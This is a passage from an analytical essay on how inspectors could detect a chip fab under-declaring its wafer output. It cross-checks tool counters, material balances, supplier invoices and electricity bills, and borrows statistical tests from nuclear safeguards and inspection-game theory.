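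If the bill became law and worked as intended, it would reduce China's ability to make advanced chips, but it would also end the best foreign record of how many China had made. ChinaTalk expects many of the engineers would stay, because they are Chinese and the fabs would value their skills. They would probably keep reading the same counters, but their reports would go to a Chinese employer. Dutch and Japanese files would still contain the earlier readings.

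Vendors also have reasons to withhold evidence. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales under the bill. A company with that much business in China might hesitate to give inspectors evidence against a Chinese customer. A vendor that had illegally serviced a restricted fab would have a stronger reason to hide its records, because they would incriminate it.

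Even an honest vendor may have promised its customers confidentiality. Data from tools can reveal how a fab makes its chips, and SEMI lists this data among the industry's most valuable secrets. The lithography-pass calculation needs very little of it, so a vendor could give the inspector the monthly wafer count for each tool and leave out the recipes and sensor readings. The inspector would still have to keep the counts secret, because a competitor could use them to estimate the fab's output.

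### What car odometers show

The best measurements of how well outside readings deter this kind of fraud come from used cars. When a seller winds back an odometer or a forger lowers a tool counter, someone else may already have recorded the higher number.

The European Parliament's 2017 study *Odometer tampering* describes two Belgian laws aimed at stopping odometer fraud. The first, passed in 2000, banned winding back odometers and required garages to write the mileage in a booklet kept in the car, but it had little effect. The second, passed in 2004, led to a central register called Car-Pass. Garages have to report a reading to the register whenever they work on a car, and sellers have to show buyers the car's history from it. The share of Belgian cars with altered odometers fell from 8.6% in 2006, when the register opened, to almost zero within two years.

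Both laws made tampering illegal, so the ban alone seems unlikely to explain the second law's success. Publicity and tougher enforcement probably contributed, but an important difference was that the seller no longer had the only copy of the record. Better odometers are an unlikely explanation because the European rules requiring stronger protection against tampering took effect only in 2017.

The improvement has lasted. Car-Pass' *Annual Report* for 2025 counts 1,466 probable cases of fraud, compared with more than 60,000 a year before the register existed. Fraud fell more slowly in the Netherlands, which started a voluntary register in 1991. Sellers had altered an estimated 13–14% of odometers at that time, and the rate was still 8–9% just before reporting became compulsory in 2014. It fell to about 1% by 2017.

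Cars that cross a border are harder to check. In 2025, Car-Pass found fraud in 0.12% of domestic sales and 0.50% of imports, and it had foreign odometer readings for only just over half of the imported cars. Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to exchange readings in 2016, and Car-Pass' *Exchange of odometer readings between EU member states urgently needed* reports that fraud in cars from the Netherlands then fell by 90% in a few years. A second-hand tool from another country is similarly hard to check, because its early readings may be in the files of a previous owner or a different branch of the vendor.

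A register includes only the fraud that has been detected. *Belgium keeps 8th spot in Europe's used car market transparency index*, a Brussels Times article labeled "promoted", gives a fraud rate of 2.1% for cars checked in Belgium by carVertical, which sells vehicle histories. That is many times the Car-Pass rate. The figure probably overstates the problem, because people may be more likely to pay for a check on a car they already distrust, but some fraud may well be missing from the official register.

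Fabs differ from used cars in ways that mostly favour the forger. Car-Pass received readings from 14,597 companies and branches in 2025, far more than a dishonest seller could bribe. A fab may have only a few vendors with useful counter readings, and a government could put pressure on those within its reach. Dishonest car sellers also tend to remove a lot of mileage, an average of 79,379 kilometres in 2025, while the forger in the example needs to hide only 5% of a year's production.

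Small changes are hard to detect if the forger knows the last recorded value. According to the European Parliament study, a seller can set an odometer to just above the last recorded reading. Belgian cars have a reading recorded about every five months on average, and a typical car travels about 6,000 kilometres in that time. A seller who knows the last reading could therefore remove up to about that distance, or 5–6% of the average used car's mileage, without contradicting the register.

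This is less of a problem if the forger acts years later, because the vendor already has readings from before and after the suspect year. But a government that planned the deception from the start could have a technician take 5% off each month's count before the vendor's visit. The readings would still always rise, and nothing in them would look wrong. Remote monitoring would make this difficult by leaving no gap between readings in which to change the count. Without remote monitoring, the inspector would have to compare the counters with something else that the extra wafers used up.

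## Compare the log with purchases and utility bills

A technician can take 5% off a tool counter every month, but the fab still needs materials and power for the wafers it hides. In the running example, the fab used 12,000 more blank wafers than its log accounts for, plus the chemicals, gases, electricity and water to process them. Other companies supplied most of these and kept their own sales records. However, converting litres or kilowatt-hours into wafers can easily introduce an error of more than 5%.

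### The balance for one material

An inspector can work out how much of a material the fab used from its stocks and purchases:

Use = opening stock + purchases − closing stock − resale − disposal

Disposal here means material that the fab threw away unused. The table gives invented figures for blank wafers.

| Item | Blank wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 30,000 |
| Purchases | +310,000 |
| Closing stock | −27,000 |
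| Resold or returned | −2,000 |
| Thrown away unused | −1,000 |
| Used | 310,000 |

The log shows 240,000 production wafers and 58,000 new test wafers, a total of 298,000, which leaves 12,000 unexplained. The inspector should count wafers started rather than wafers finished, because a blank wafer leaves the storeroom about three months before the finished wafer leaves the fab.

American fabs that report greenhouse gas emissions already do this calculation for some gases. US federal regulations (eCFR) give a formula for calculating yearly use of fluorinated gases and nitrous oxide from stocks, acquisitions and disbursements. *Monitoring and QA/QC requirements*, also in the eCFR, requires each year's opening stock to equal the previous year's closing stock and the fab to keep records of both.

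That last rule is useful against a forger who claims that the 12,000 missing wafers are still in the storeroom. False stock carries over from year to year, so if the fab hides 12,000 wafers every year, its books will show 60,000 nonexistent wafers after five years. That many wafers would fill 2,400 boxes of 25, so an inspector could find the shortfall by counting boxes.

A balance over several years is also more accurate than a balance over one year. If the gap grows by 12,000 wafers a year, a 6,000-wafer error in the opening stock equals half the gap after one year but only a tenth after five. A longer period also evens out the effect of stockpiling, which a fab has good reason to do if it fears export controls. United Nations inspectors in Iraq used a balance of this kind for growth media, the nutrients that bacteria grow on.

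### From materials to wafers

Blank wafers need almost no conversion, since each production wafer starts as one blank. The main uncertainty is the number of test wafers. They would explain the gap in the example only if the fab had used 70,000 of them, 12,000 (21%) more than it logged. Invoices can help check this, because fabs usually buy cheaper, lower-grade wafers for tests. If the extra 12,000 were of the grade used for products, the fab would have to explain why it used more expensive wafers for tests. Fabs also send used test wafers to outside companies that strip and polish them for reuse, so the number of tests can rise without new purchases.

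Photoresist is the light-sensitive liquid that a fab spreads on a wafer before printing a pattern. If each coating takes 2 millilitres and each wafer needs 60 coatings, a wafer uses 120 millilitres. At that rate, the wafers in the log would need 28,800 litres for the year, but the balance shows 30,240. The fab could explain all of the difference by saying that each coating took 2.1 millilitres. To test that explanation, the inspector would have to check the recipe stored in the coating tool, preferably in a backup from the suspect year. Different layers also need different resists, and technicians waste some of the liquid when they flush the pipes. However, photoresist expires, often within about a year, which limits how much the fab can plausibly claim to have stockpiled.

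Nitrogen trifluoride is a gas that cleans the inside of deposition chambers. The supplier delivers it in containers, and the fab replaces each one before it is quite empty. If a twentieth of the gas goes back to the supplier, an inspector who assumes that the fab emptied every container will overestimate use by about 5%, which is as large as the forger's gap. To account for this, American rules require the fab to calculate the usual remainder, called the heel, from the weight or pressure at which it normally changes a container. If the fab changes a large container at a weight or pressure more than 20% away from the usual one, it has to measure what is left.

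Even with an accurate figure for the gas, the number of wafers remains uncertain. A fab that cleans a chamber after every five wafers instead of every four uses 20% less gas per wafer. *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, from the Berlin think tank interface, explains that gas use per wafer also rises as chip features get smaller.

American emissions rules let a fab use a model that predicts gas consumption from a measure such as wafer starts or wafer passes. The fab must compare the prediction with actual consumption of its most-used fluorinated gas over at least 30 days, and the two may differ by up to 20%. Deleting 12,000 wafers from the log would lower the prediction by about 5%, so the falsified log would pass. The rule exists to divide emissions among processes, and many models may be much more accurate than it requires. According to eCFR, fabs must also report which measure they used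 and the result of the comparison, so the US Environmental Protection Agency should have both.

### Finding a conversion factor the forger did not shape

Dividing the fab's past photoresist use by its past declared output gives the wrong amount per wafer if that output is false. Dividing 30,240 litres by the declared 240,000 wafers gives 126 millilitres per wafer, and dividing the purchases by that factor gives exactly the declared output again. If the forger deleted one lot in 21 every year, the factor would stay at 126 and look reliable.

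Borrowing a factor from another fab is not a good alternative. *Fab Energy Analysis*, which compared electricity use in chip factories, found that the least efficient used more than five times as much energy per unit of production as the most efficient. Chemical use may vary less, but a factor must be accurate to within a few per cent to be useful here.

Inspectors could measure the factor themselves by counting wafers and litres for a few weeks, but it may have changed since the suspect year. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives the energy efficiency of its 3-nanometre process as 0.5 times higher in the second year of volume production. If that means 50% more output from the same energy, the energy per unit of output fell by a third. It is probably safest to measure the factor now, then use old recipes and maintenance records to correct it for changes since the suspect year.

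The mix of products is another source of error. In 2024, TSMC made 11,878 products for 522 customers, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *AWS G 00038 TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025). No inspector could measure a separate factor for each product. Counting mask layers (the patterned layers on each wafer) instead of wafers would remove much of the variation, because a chip with more layers usually needs more of every input. TSMC already reports its greenhouse gas emissions per mask layer. Eco-Business' opinion article *TSMC’s renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan’s AI chip advantage at risk* calls on the company to also set indicators for electricity per mask layer for each generation of chips.

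### Testing the fab's purchasing file

A forger with access to the accounts could lower the recorded purchases of blank wafers from 310,000 to 298,000, but the recorded payments would still have to match the bank's records. If each wafer cost $100, the fab paid $31 million, so the altered accounts would show a price of about $104 per wafer. The supplier's invoices would show the true price and number.

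Inspectors should ask each supplier for a record of everything it delivered to the fab and its affiliates. If they only ask it to confirm the invoices in the fab's file, they will miss any that someone removed. They also need to ask distributors, because a fab can buy through them without appearing in the manufacturer's accounts. Companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea have long made most of the world's 300-millimetre blank wafers, and Japanese companies dominate advanced photoresist. Much of this evidence is therefore held abroad, where a Chinese forger can't alter it.

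Customs data provide another check on imported materials. The exporting and importing countries each keep a declaration, and a government can normally alter only its own. But a declaration may give the weight and value of a shipment without the number of wafers, and the named importer may be a trading company that supplies several fabs. In that case, investigators can use the data to set an upper limit on the total the fabs received, but not to determine how much each fab received.

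Waste records are harder to interpret because most waste is a mixture. Used photoresist leaves the fab with solvents, for example, and the contractor may record only the weight of the tank. Recycling can also mislead an inspector who estimates production from the waste that leaves the site, because that waste can fall sharply with no change in output. In December 2025, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC (2025) opened a recycling centre inside one of its fabs, which it expects to divert 15,000 tonnes of waste a year, up to a third of its total in Taiwan. The gas supplier's count of returned containers is better evidence because it concerns a single material and the supplier wants its containers back.

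### How little the electricity bill changes

A simple model of the fab's electricity consumption is:

Load = fixed load + energy per wafer × wafers

*Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hopf, Ismail and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of this form, with a fixed load, mainly from the clean room, and an additional load proportional to production. The researchers assumed this straight-line relationship based on earlier observations.

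According to 3BL Media's *Leading Chipmakers Aim to Make New Fabs More Sustainable*, which carries material from the toolmaker Applied Materials, an advanced fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month uses about a terawatt-hour of electricity a year. That is roughly 1,670 kilowatt-hours per wafer, so the declared 240,000 wafers would need about 400 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

If 35% of this load varies with output, the fixed load is 260 GWh and each wafer adds about 583 kWh. The 12,000 hidden wafers add 7 GWh, so 5% more wafers raise consumption by only 1.75%.

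The same arithmetic magnifies errors. If the inspector's estimate of the expected load is uncertain by 2.1%, or 8.4 GWh, the wafer estimate is uncertain by 2.1 / 0.35 = 6%, or 14,400 wafers, which is more than the number hidden.

An uncertainty of 2.1% may be too low. TSMC reports that the 2,141 energy-saving changes it made in 2025 save about 900 GWh a year. Its 5,780 GWh of renewable energy was 20.1% of its electricity, so it used about 28,800 GWh in total, and the savings were about 3% of that. A fab that saved energy at that rate could make 5% more wafers and still receive a smaller bill.

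The assumption that 35% of a fab's energy use varies with output may also be too high. In *Simulation for an Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing Network* (2024), Ehm, Ismail and colleagues at the German chipmaker Infineon studied a fab where the tools used 34% of the energy and the building's infrastructure used 66%. Assuming that 35% varies therefore means treating nearly all the tools' power as variable. But fabs keep idle tools warm and ready to run, which takes power regardless of output. When the researchers counted this standby power as fixed, the fixed share rose to about 90%, compared with the older rule of thumb of 70%.

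| Share of load that varies | Basis | Extra load from 5% more wafers | Error in wafers from a 2.1% error in load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Tools use half the power, and all of it varies | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 35% | Assumption in the example | 1.75% | 6% |
| 30% | Older rule of thumb | 1.5% | 7% |
| 10% | Simulation by Infineon staff | 0.5% | 21% |

The 90% figure comes from a simulation of two simplified products. The researchers had consumption data only for whole buildings, so they adjusted the model until its total matched that data, then checked the result against measurements from selected tools. A fab that makes AI processors could well have a different share. Estimates of how much of a fab's power the tools use also vary. The estimate in the 3BL Media article is half, while SEMI's *Being "Idle" to Make Money* attributes the vast majority to tools and supporting equipment such as vacuum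 pumps. But McKinsey's finding that energy costs stay fairly stable when production falls supports the conclusion that most of the load is fixed. In the data that Ehm and colleagues used, output rose slightly while consumption fell, probably because the infrastructure had become more efficient.

Their two products needed different amounts of variable energy per wafer, 32.5 kilowatt-hours for one and 45.7 for the other, so the product mix also affects the average. If the first product's share of production had dropped from 59% to 49%, average variable energy per wafer would have risen by about 3.5%, and an inspector could have mistaken the extra energy use for 3.5% more wafers.

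Annual electricity totals are therefore of little use for finding a hidden 5%, but they could still reveal a much larger lie. If a fab had made twice as many wafers as it declared, its load would be about 10% higher than expected even with the lowest share in the table.

Company-wide figures are no better. TSMC's *Sustainability Accounting Standards Board Index* gives total production of about 15, 16 and 17 million wafers for three successive years, counting smaller wafers as fractions of a 300-millimetre one. Rounding to the nearest million alone can cause a 3% error. These totals are also close to the company's stated annual capacity of more than 16 million in 2024, so they may reflect capacity rather than actual production.

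### What hourly readings add

Electricity data are much better at showing when a fab was working than how much it made. A forger might explain low output by claiming that the fab stopped processing wafers for two weeks. The fab in the example used an average of 46 megawatts. During a complete stop, this should have fallen to about 30 megawatts, or to about 41 if only 10% of the load varies. Either drop should be visible in hourly readings, because the inspector is looking for the loss of all production rather than a 5% change. Hot weather could raise the cooling load by several megawatts, but it is unlikely to start and end at the same hours as the claimed stop.

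The restart can also help test the claim. Ehm and colleagues report that a tool may take up to a week to return to its previous conditions after a full shutdown, so it would be odd for a fab to say that it had switched everything off for three days and then log normal production the next morning. If the fab says that the tools were only idling, messages between the tools and the fab's control system may help check this. Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab* describes SEMI E167, an industry standard under which the control system sends a tool its expected idle time so that the tool can save power. A fab that used the standard might have a record of the expected idle periods.

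Monthly bills may be enough to expose false dates. Suppose a forger changed the log to move a fifth of January's work into December and get around a production cap. If 35% of the electricity load varies with production, the altered log would imply 7% more electricity than normal in December and 7% less in January. Two nearly equal bills would contradict the log. This comparison is more reliable than an annual total because the fab had almost the same building, tools and products in both months. But if only 10% of the load varies, each bill should change by just 2%, and a cold week or a public holiday could hide that.

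Hourly data add little in the deletion example. The fab processed the secret lots alongside the others, and they made up about 5% of its work in nearly every hour, so they raised the load slightly without producing a distinctive peak. If the inspector fitted the electricity model to the falsified log, the energy per wafer would come out 5% too high and everything else would look normal. Hourly data would help more if the fab had processed the secret lots mainly at night, when the log showed idle tools.

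The utility may have deleted the hourly readings for the suspect year. Large customers often pay partly according to their highest load, so an old monthly bill may show the peak as well as the total. The inspector also has to know which buildings the meter covered. Hopf and colleagues note that companies often have consumption data only for whole buildings. SEMI mentions that some fabs have built their own power plants, and a utility bill would not include that electricity. The inspector would then need the power plant's meter readings or an account of the fuel it burned.

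### Water

Fabs rinse wafers with large amounts of very pure water and recycle much of it. A fab that reuses 80% of its water takes the other 20% from outside. Raising the reused share to 81% cuts that intake by 5%, which almost exactly offsets the water needed for 5% more wafers. Such changes are routine. UMC reports that it saved 1.023 million tonnes of water in 2024 through recycling and more efficient processes.

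One advantage of water data is that outsiders sometimes inspect a fab's water systems. In March 2025, auditors applying the Alliance for Water Stewardship standard spent four days at TSMC's Hsinchu site and examined its water purification and wastewater treatment systems. If the auditors kept the recycling rates and meter readings, an inspector could use those records to check the fab's later account of that year. Like electricity data, water data is probably more useful for showing that a supposedly idle fab was running than for counting its wafers.

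### False scrap and stock losses

A forger who cannot change the suppliers' invoices can try to explain where the materials went. The table lists some likely explanations and the evidence each should have left if true.

| Explanation | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Blank wafers broken or contaminated in storage | Incident report, claim against the supplier or insurer, scrap buyer's receipt |
| Photoresist thrown away after it expired | Batch numbers, expiry dates, hazardous waste receipts |
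| Gas lost in a leak | Alarm records, safety report, weights of the containers |
| More test wafers | Tool counters, measurement results, invoices for polishing used wafers |
| Production wafers scrapped partway through | Trace data that stop at the right step, the scrap itself |

None of these documents is hard to forge, and a large chipmaker's auditors might not bother to check a loss as small as $1.2 million, the cost of 12,000 blank wafers at $100 each. But the supplier might find it odd if the fab said the wafers arrived contaminated and never asked for a refund, even though a fab normally would.

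The forger's larger problem is that the hidden wafers used up extra silicon, photoresist and gas in nearly the same proportion. A dropped shipment of wafers would not also cause 1,440 litres of photoresist to expire, so the forger needs a separate accident for each material, and each accident has to account for about 5%. How much weight an inspector should give this coincidence depends on how independent the measurements are, which the combined test addresses.

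The best cover story would account for all the materials at once. The fab could say it used them on 12,000 experimental wafers that it ran through the whole route and later destroyed. This would also explain the tool counters and the electricity use. But those wafers would make up 480 lots, which should have entries in the production log, and engineers should have written reports about what they learned. A forger who had already deleted the lots would have to put them back in the log under another name. A government that planned ahead could record the secret wafers as experiments from the start, and then the purchases, counters and bills would all agree with the log.

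## Combine the discrepancies and decide what they show

In the running example, the tool counters, the consumables, the vendors' service records and the electricity bills each imply that the fab made 252,000 wafers, 5% more than it declared. Any one of these sources could be wrong by several per cent. All four are much less likely to be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, unless they share a mistake or someone has tampered with them. Inspectors can quantify this with methods from nuclear safeguards, which check that no uranium or plutonium has gone missing, and from chemical engineering, which uses similar tests to find faulty flow meters.

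### False alarms and missed detections

A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error. If errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), an estimate falls within one standard error of the truth about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. If the counter estimate has a standard error of 1.5%, a gap of 5% is 3.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If the electricity estimate has a standard error of 6%, the same gap is only 0.8 standard errors, and about one honest fab in five would show a gap at least that large in the same direction.

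The inspector has to choose a threshold above which a gap counts as a discrepancy. An honest fab that lands above it causes a false alarm, and a dishonest one that stays below it is a missed detection. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed detections. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, give the standard formula:

Chance of detection = Φ(μ/σ − z)

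Here μ is the true gap, σ is its standard error, z is the threshold in standard errors, and Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed error is less than x standard errors. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. A fab whose true gap was 1.64 standard errors would then go undetected half the time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for a 90% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, according to *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021). Meeting that goal requires a true gap of at least 2.9 standard errors. Jaech's *Control Charts for MUF's* describes a slightly stricter alarm threshold of two standard errors as common practice in nuclear accounting, which would give a false alarm rate of about 2.3%.

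### How nuclear inspectors account for material

Nuclear inspectors use a balance like the one for blank wafers to calculate "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even an honest plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error (sigma-MUF). Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* calculates sigma-MUF from random errors, which change with every measurement, and systematic errors, which stay the same until someone recalibrates the instrument.

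Systematic errors sometimes cancel. Suppose a gauge on the fab's photoresist store reads 2% high, and the store holds 5,000 litres at both the start and the end of the year. Both readings are 100 litres too high, so the calculated change in stock is still correct. But if the fab also measures its deliveries with a gauge that reads 2% high, the account will include about 600 litres of photoresist that never existed, enough for 5,000 wafers. Measuring more deliveries with the same gauge would not reduce this error.

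The calculation also assumes that the plant's figures are honest. An IAEA statistics manual lists three main tests: one on MUF, one on D (the difference between the operator's measurements and the inspectors') and one on MUF − D. If a forger removes 12,000 blank wafers from the fab's purchasing file, the fab's own account balances and its MUF is zero, but an account based on the suppliers' figures is 12,000 wafers short. D is then 0 − 12,000 = −12,000, so MUF − D is 12,000, the shortage the forger hid. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* shows how to split the variance of MUF − D (the square of its standard error) into three components, which helps inspectors work out what kinds of falsification they are likely to miss.

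### Combining the four sources

The best way to combine independent estimates of the same quantity is to give the more precise ones more weight. In inverse-variance weighting, each weight is one divided by the square of the standard error:

Combined gap = Σ(gap / σ²) / Σ(1 / σ²)

Combined standard error = 1 / √Σ(1 / σ²)

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the sources. The standard errors in the table are assumptions for the example, because nobody has measured them on a real fab.

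| Source | Standard error | Weight | 5% gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counters | 1.5% | 69% | 3.3 |
| Consumables | 3% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Service records | 4% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Electricity | 6% | 4% | 0.8 |
| All four combined | 1.24% | 100% | 4.0 |

If the fab were honest and its errors followed a normal distribution, the chance of a combined gap of 4.0 standard errors or more would be about one in 30,000. Real errors produce extreme values more often than that distribution predicts, so the true chance is higher, but the gap would still need an explanation.

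Most of this strength comes from the counters. Without them, the combined standard error rises to 2.23% and the gap falls from 4.0 to 2.2 standard errors. Leaving out only the electricity bills reduces the gap to 3.9, so an inspector short of time could skip them.

The result also depends on who estimates the standard errors. If the true errors were 50% larger than the table assumes, the gap would be only 2.7 standard errors. A fab with something to hide would therefore want inspectors to believe that its records were imprecise. Nuclear regulators often set a limit on sigma-MUF, according to Sandia National Laboratories. An agreement on chips could do the same, so that a fab could not benefit from keeping poor accounts.

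### When the sources share an error

The combined figure of 1.24% assumes that the four sources have separate causes of error. Test wafers could violate this assumption because they pass through the tools, use up chemicals, wear out parts and take some electricity. If the inspector's allowance for them is too low, all four sources will overestimate production.

Suppose that this adds a shared error of 2% to every source. Weighting cannot reduce it, so the inspector has to add it afterwards:

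√(1.24² + 2²) = 2.36%

The 5% gap is now only 2.1 standard errors, slightly less than with three fully independent sources and no counters. The next table shows how this affects the chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Evidence | Combined standard error | 5% gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting a 5% gap | Gap detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 1.24% | 4.0 | 99% | 3.6% (8,700 wafers) |
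| The same without the counters | 2.23% | 2.2 | 73% | 6.5% (15,700 wafers) |
| Four sources with a shared 2% error | 2.36% | 2.1 | 68% | 6.9% (16,500 wafers) |

More sources of the same kind would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number of them, the shared 2% would remain and the gap could never exceed 2.5 standard errors. More years would not help either if the allowance for test wafers was wrong by the same percentage every year. The inspector would do better to find out how many test wafers the fab really ran.

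Studies of nuclear reactors suggest the same thing. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) analyses a test that monitors a reactor by counting antineutrinos, particles the reactor emits while running. The test could reach its target of 95% detection with 5% false alarms if it ran for long enough and the detector was unbiased. Detector bias and deliberate shifts by the operator were among the factors that most reduced its performance.

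### If the forger resets the counters

Now suppose the forger lowers the tool counters until they match the declared 240,000 wafers. The other three sources still show a 5% gap. Because the counters have 69% of the weight, the combined gap falls to 1.6%, or 1.3 standard errors, which is below the threshold.

The inspector can also test whether the sources agree with one another. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared distance of each source from the combined gap, measured in standard errors:

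χ² = Σ((gap − combined gap)² / σ²)

With four sources and one average calculated from them, the statistic has three degrees of freedom, and it would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time if the sources were honest. Here it is 3.5, with 1.1 from the altered counters and 2.4 from the other three sources. Honest sources would disagree at least this much about a third of the time, so the altered counters pass the test. The gap in the other three sources would have to be about 7.5% for the counters to fail.

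Chemical engineers use the same statistic. The flow into a tank should equal the flow out plus any change in the amount stored, but the meters never agree exactly. Bagajewicz's *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade* explains how engineers adjust the readings as little as possible, with larger adjustments for less precise meters, until the flows balance. They then look for gross errors, which are too large to be ordinary measurement noise. The "global test" applies chi-square to all the imbalances together, but it does not show which meter is wrong. The "measurement test" checks each meter's adjustment separately.

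In the fab example, the measurement test gives 1.9 for the counters, 1.3 for the consumables, 0.9 for the service records and 0.6 for the electricity. The counters look the most suspicious, but not by much. If the inspector had decided beforehand to test only whether the counters were too low, the threshold would be 1.64 and they would fail. Running the same one-sided test on all four sources would raise the threshold to about 2.2 to keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, and the counters would pass. The inspector has to choose the counters before seeing the results, because choosing them for looking odd would effectively mean testing all four.

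The counters have the most weight, so a forger gains most by altering them. Inspectors should therefore always calculate the result without them as well. If the tools contain signs of a reset that no vendor recorded, the inspector can rely on the other three sources, which still show a gap of 2.2 standard errors. Commercial software for chemical plants similarly removes the most suspect measurement and runs the test again, although Bagajewicz warns that the measurement test can identify the wrong meter.

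Very close agreement can also be suspicious. Four honest sources with these standard errors are very unlikely to all show a gap of exactly 5% (the example uses equal gaps to keep the arithmetic simple). A chi-square value below about 0.35 should occur only about one time in 20, and may mean that someone copied one source from another or overestimated the errors.

The available measurements can't always distinguish one error from another. In one of Bagajewicz's examples, 100 units flow into a piece of equipment and 95 flow out. A leak of five units, a first meter that reads five too high, or a second meter that reads five too low would explain the difference equally well. Similarly, no further calculation with the same data will show whether hidden wafers or a wrong conversion factor caused the photoresist gap.

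### Monthly tests and lies spread thinly

An inspector might test each month separately to find out when the falsification happened. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the months are independent, an honest fab has a 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To reduce that chance to 5%, the inspector has to raise the threshold for each month from 1.64 to about 2.6 standard errors.

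The same percentage gap is also harder to detect in one month's data than in a full year's. If all the errors are random and independent, the combined standard error for a month is 4.3%, which is √12 times the annual figure, so a 5% gap is only 1.2 standard errors. With the higher threshold, the twelve monthly tests together have a 59% chance of detecting the hidden wafers, compared with 99% for a single test on the annual total.

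Sandia National Laboratories reports that Avenhaus and Jaech found the same result in nuclear accounting. When material disappears gradually in an unknown pattern, the best test for a fixed period uses only the total. Taking extra balances within the period or dividing the plant into smaller areas doesn't improve the chance of detection, but it can show when or where a loss occurred. An inspector could therefore use the annual total to decide whether there is a discrepancy and the monthly figures to investigate it.

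The monthly discrepancies should be added without weights. It makes sense to weight the four sources by precision because they all estimate the same number, but each month covers different wafers, and a forger could hide more of them in the months with the poorest records. Avenhaus and Zamir work out the best plan for an operator who knows this. If two periods are equally precise, the operator takes half the material in each. If the periods are independent and one has twice the standard error of the other, the operator takes four times as much in the less precise one. A government planning to hide chips would therefore favour years with little remote monitoring, or years whose detailed records the fab was about to delete.

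The fab could also hide the 12,000 wafers over five years, at 2,400 a year, or 1% of its declared output, and the state would still end up with just as many secret processors. Separate annual tests with a total false alarm rate of 5% have less than a 30% chance of detecting this. A test on the five-year total has a 56% chance if the errors are random, because random errors partly cancel while the hidden wafers add up. If the sources share a 2% error that never changes, the five-year test has a 12% chance.

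Inspectors monitoring current production can't wait five years for a total. They can use a cumulative sum (cusum) test, which updates a running total of the discrepancies after each period and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. In a common version, the inspector subtracts a small allowance each time and never lets the total fall below zero, so a long honest period can't offset later cheating.

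Neighbouring periods share an inventory count, so an error in that count affects both. If the fab counts too many wafers in the storeroom on 31 January, January will appear to have used too few and February too many. Burr and Hamada (2014) transform a series of nuclear balances to make the values independent of one another, then apply cusum tests. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) used a simulation to test a cusum that analyses two kinds of data together. Over 1,000 trials, it detected diverted shipments sooner than methods that analysed each kind separately, at every false alarm rate tested. However, the method needed training data, and the inspector of a fab may have no period known to be honest to train it on.

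Inspectors who test hundreds of tools or months separately can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. They rank the results from strongest to weakest, then apply a strict threshold to the first and slightly looser ones to those that follow. The reactor study used this method. It is useful for choosing which tools to examine, but an accusation against a government calls for stricter control of false alarms.

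### What inspection games add

Ordinary statistical methods treat errors as accidental, but a forger introduces them deliberately. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection from quality control because a faulty machine does not try to evade detection. An inspection game is a mathematical model in which the inspector and the inspected party each choose the best response to the other.

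Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple condition for deterrence. Suppose a state gains d if it cheats without being caught, loses b if it is caught, and gets zero if it is honest. Without false alarms, it does better to be honest if:

Chance of detection > d / (b + d)

If a state gains three times as much from undetected cheating as it loses from being punished, the chance of detection has to exceed 75% to deter it. The four independent sources together would deter this state because they give a 99% chance of detection, but without the counters the chance falls to 73%, which is too low. If a state valued hidden chips at 200 times the harm of being caught, the chance of detection would have to exceed 99.5%, so heavier penalties might do more to deter it than better statistics.

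False alarms complicate this because they also hurt honest states. An inspector who wants to avoid false alarms has no reason to test a state that is certain to be honest. But once the inspector stops testing, the state has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus finds that the state cheats some of the time in the version of the game where the inspector only decides whether to verify.

The result changes if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces the false alarm rate in advance. There is then a rate at which the state has nothing to gain by cheating, and in the model's solution the state behaves legally. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion for inspections repeated over time. These results support publishing the thresholds, even though a forger could then try to stay just below them.

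Avenhaus and Krieger devote a chapter to a model by Avenhaus and Canty in which the timing of inspections matters. Both sides make decisions as events unfold, and inspections can produce false alarms as well as missed detections. Avenhaus describes a similar game with one inspection partway through the year, where the state may start cheating either at the beginning of the year or right after the inspection. A fab that chose the second option would start lowering the counters just after a vendor's technician had read them.

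Avenhaus and Zamir study an operator who sees the first period's result and can abandon the plan if the measured gap looks too large. A government can't unmake chips from past years, but it could react in a similar way. If inspectors announced a large gap for 2024 before examining 2023, the government might quickly "correct" its 2023 declaration and call the gap a clerical error. Inspectors should therefore finish the calculations for all the years before revealing any results.

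Deterrence can only affect decisions that a state has yet to make. A fab may have made secret chips years before inspectors arrive, but the government still has to decide whether to declare them. A credible test could make an honest declaration the safer choice.

### Reaching a finding

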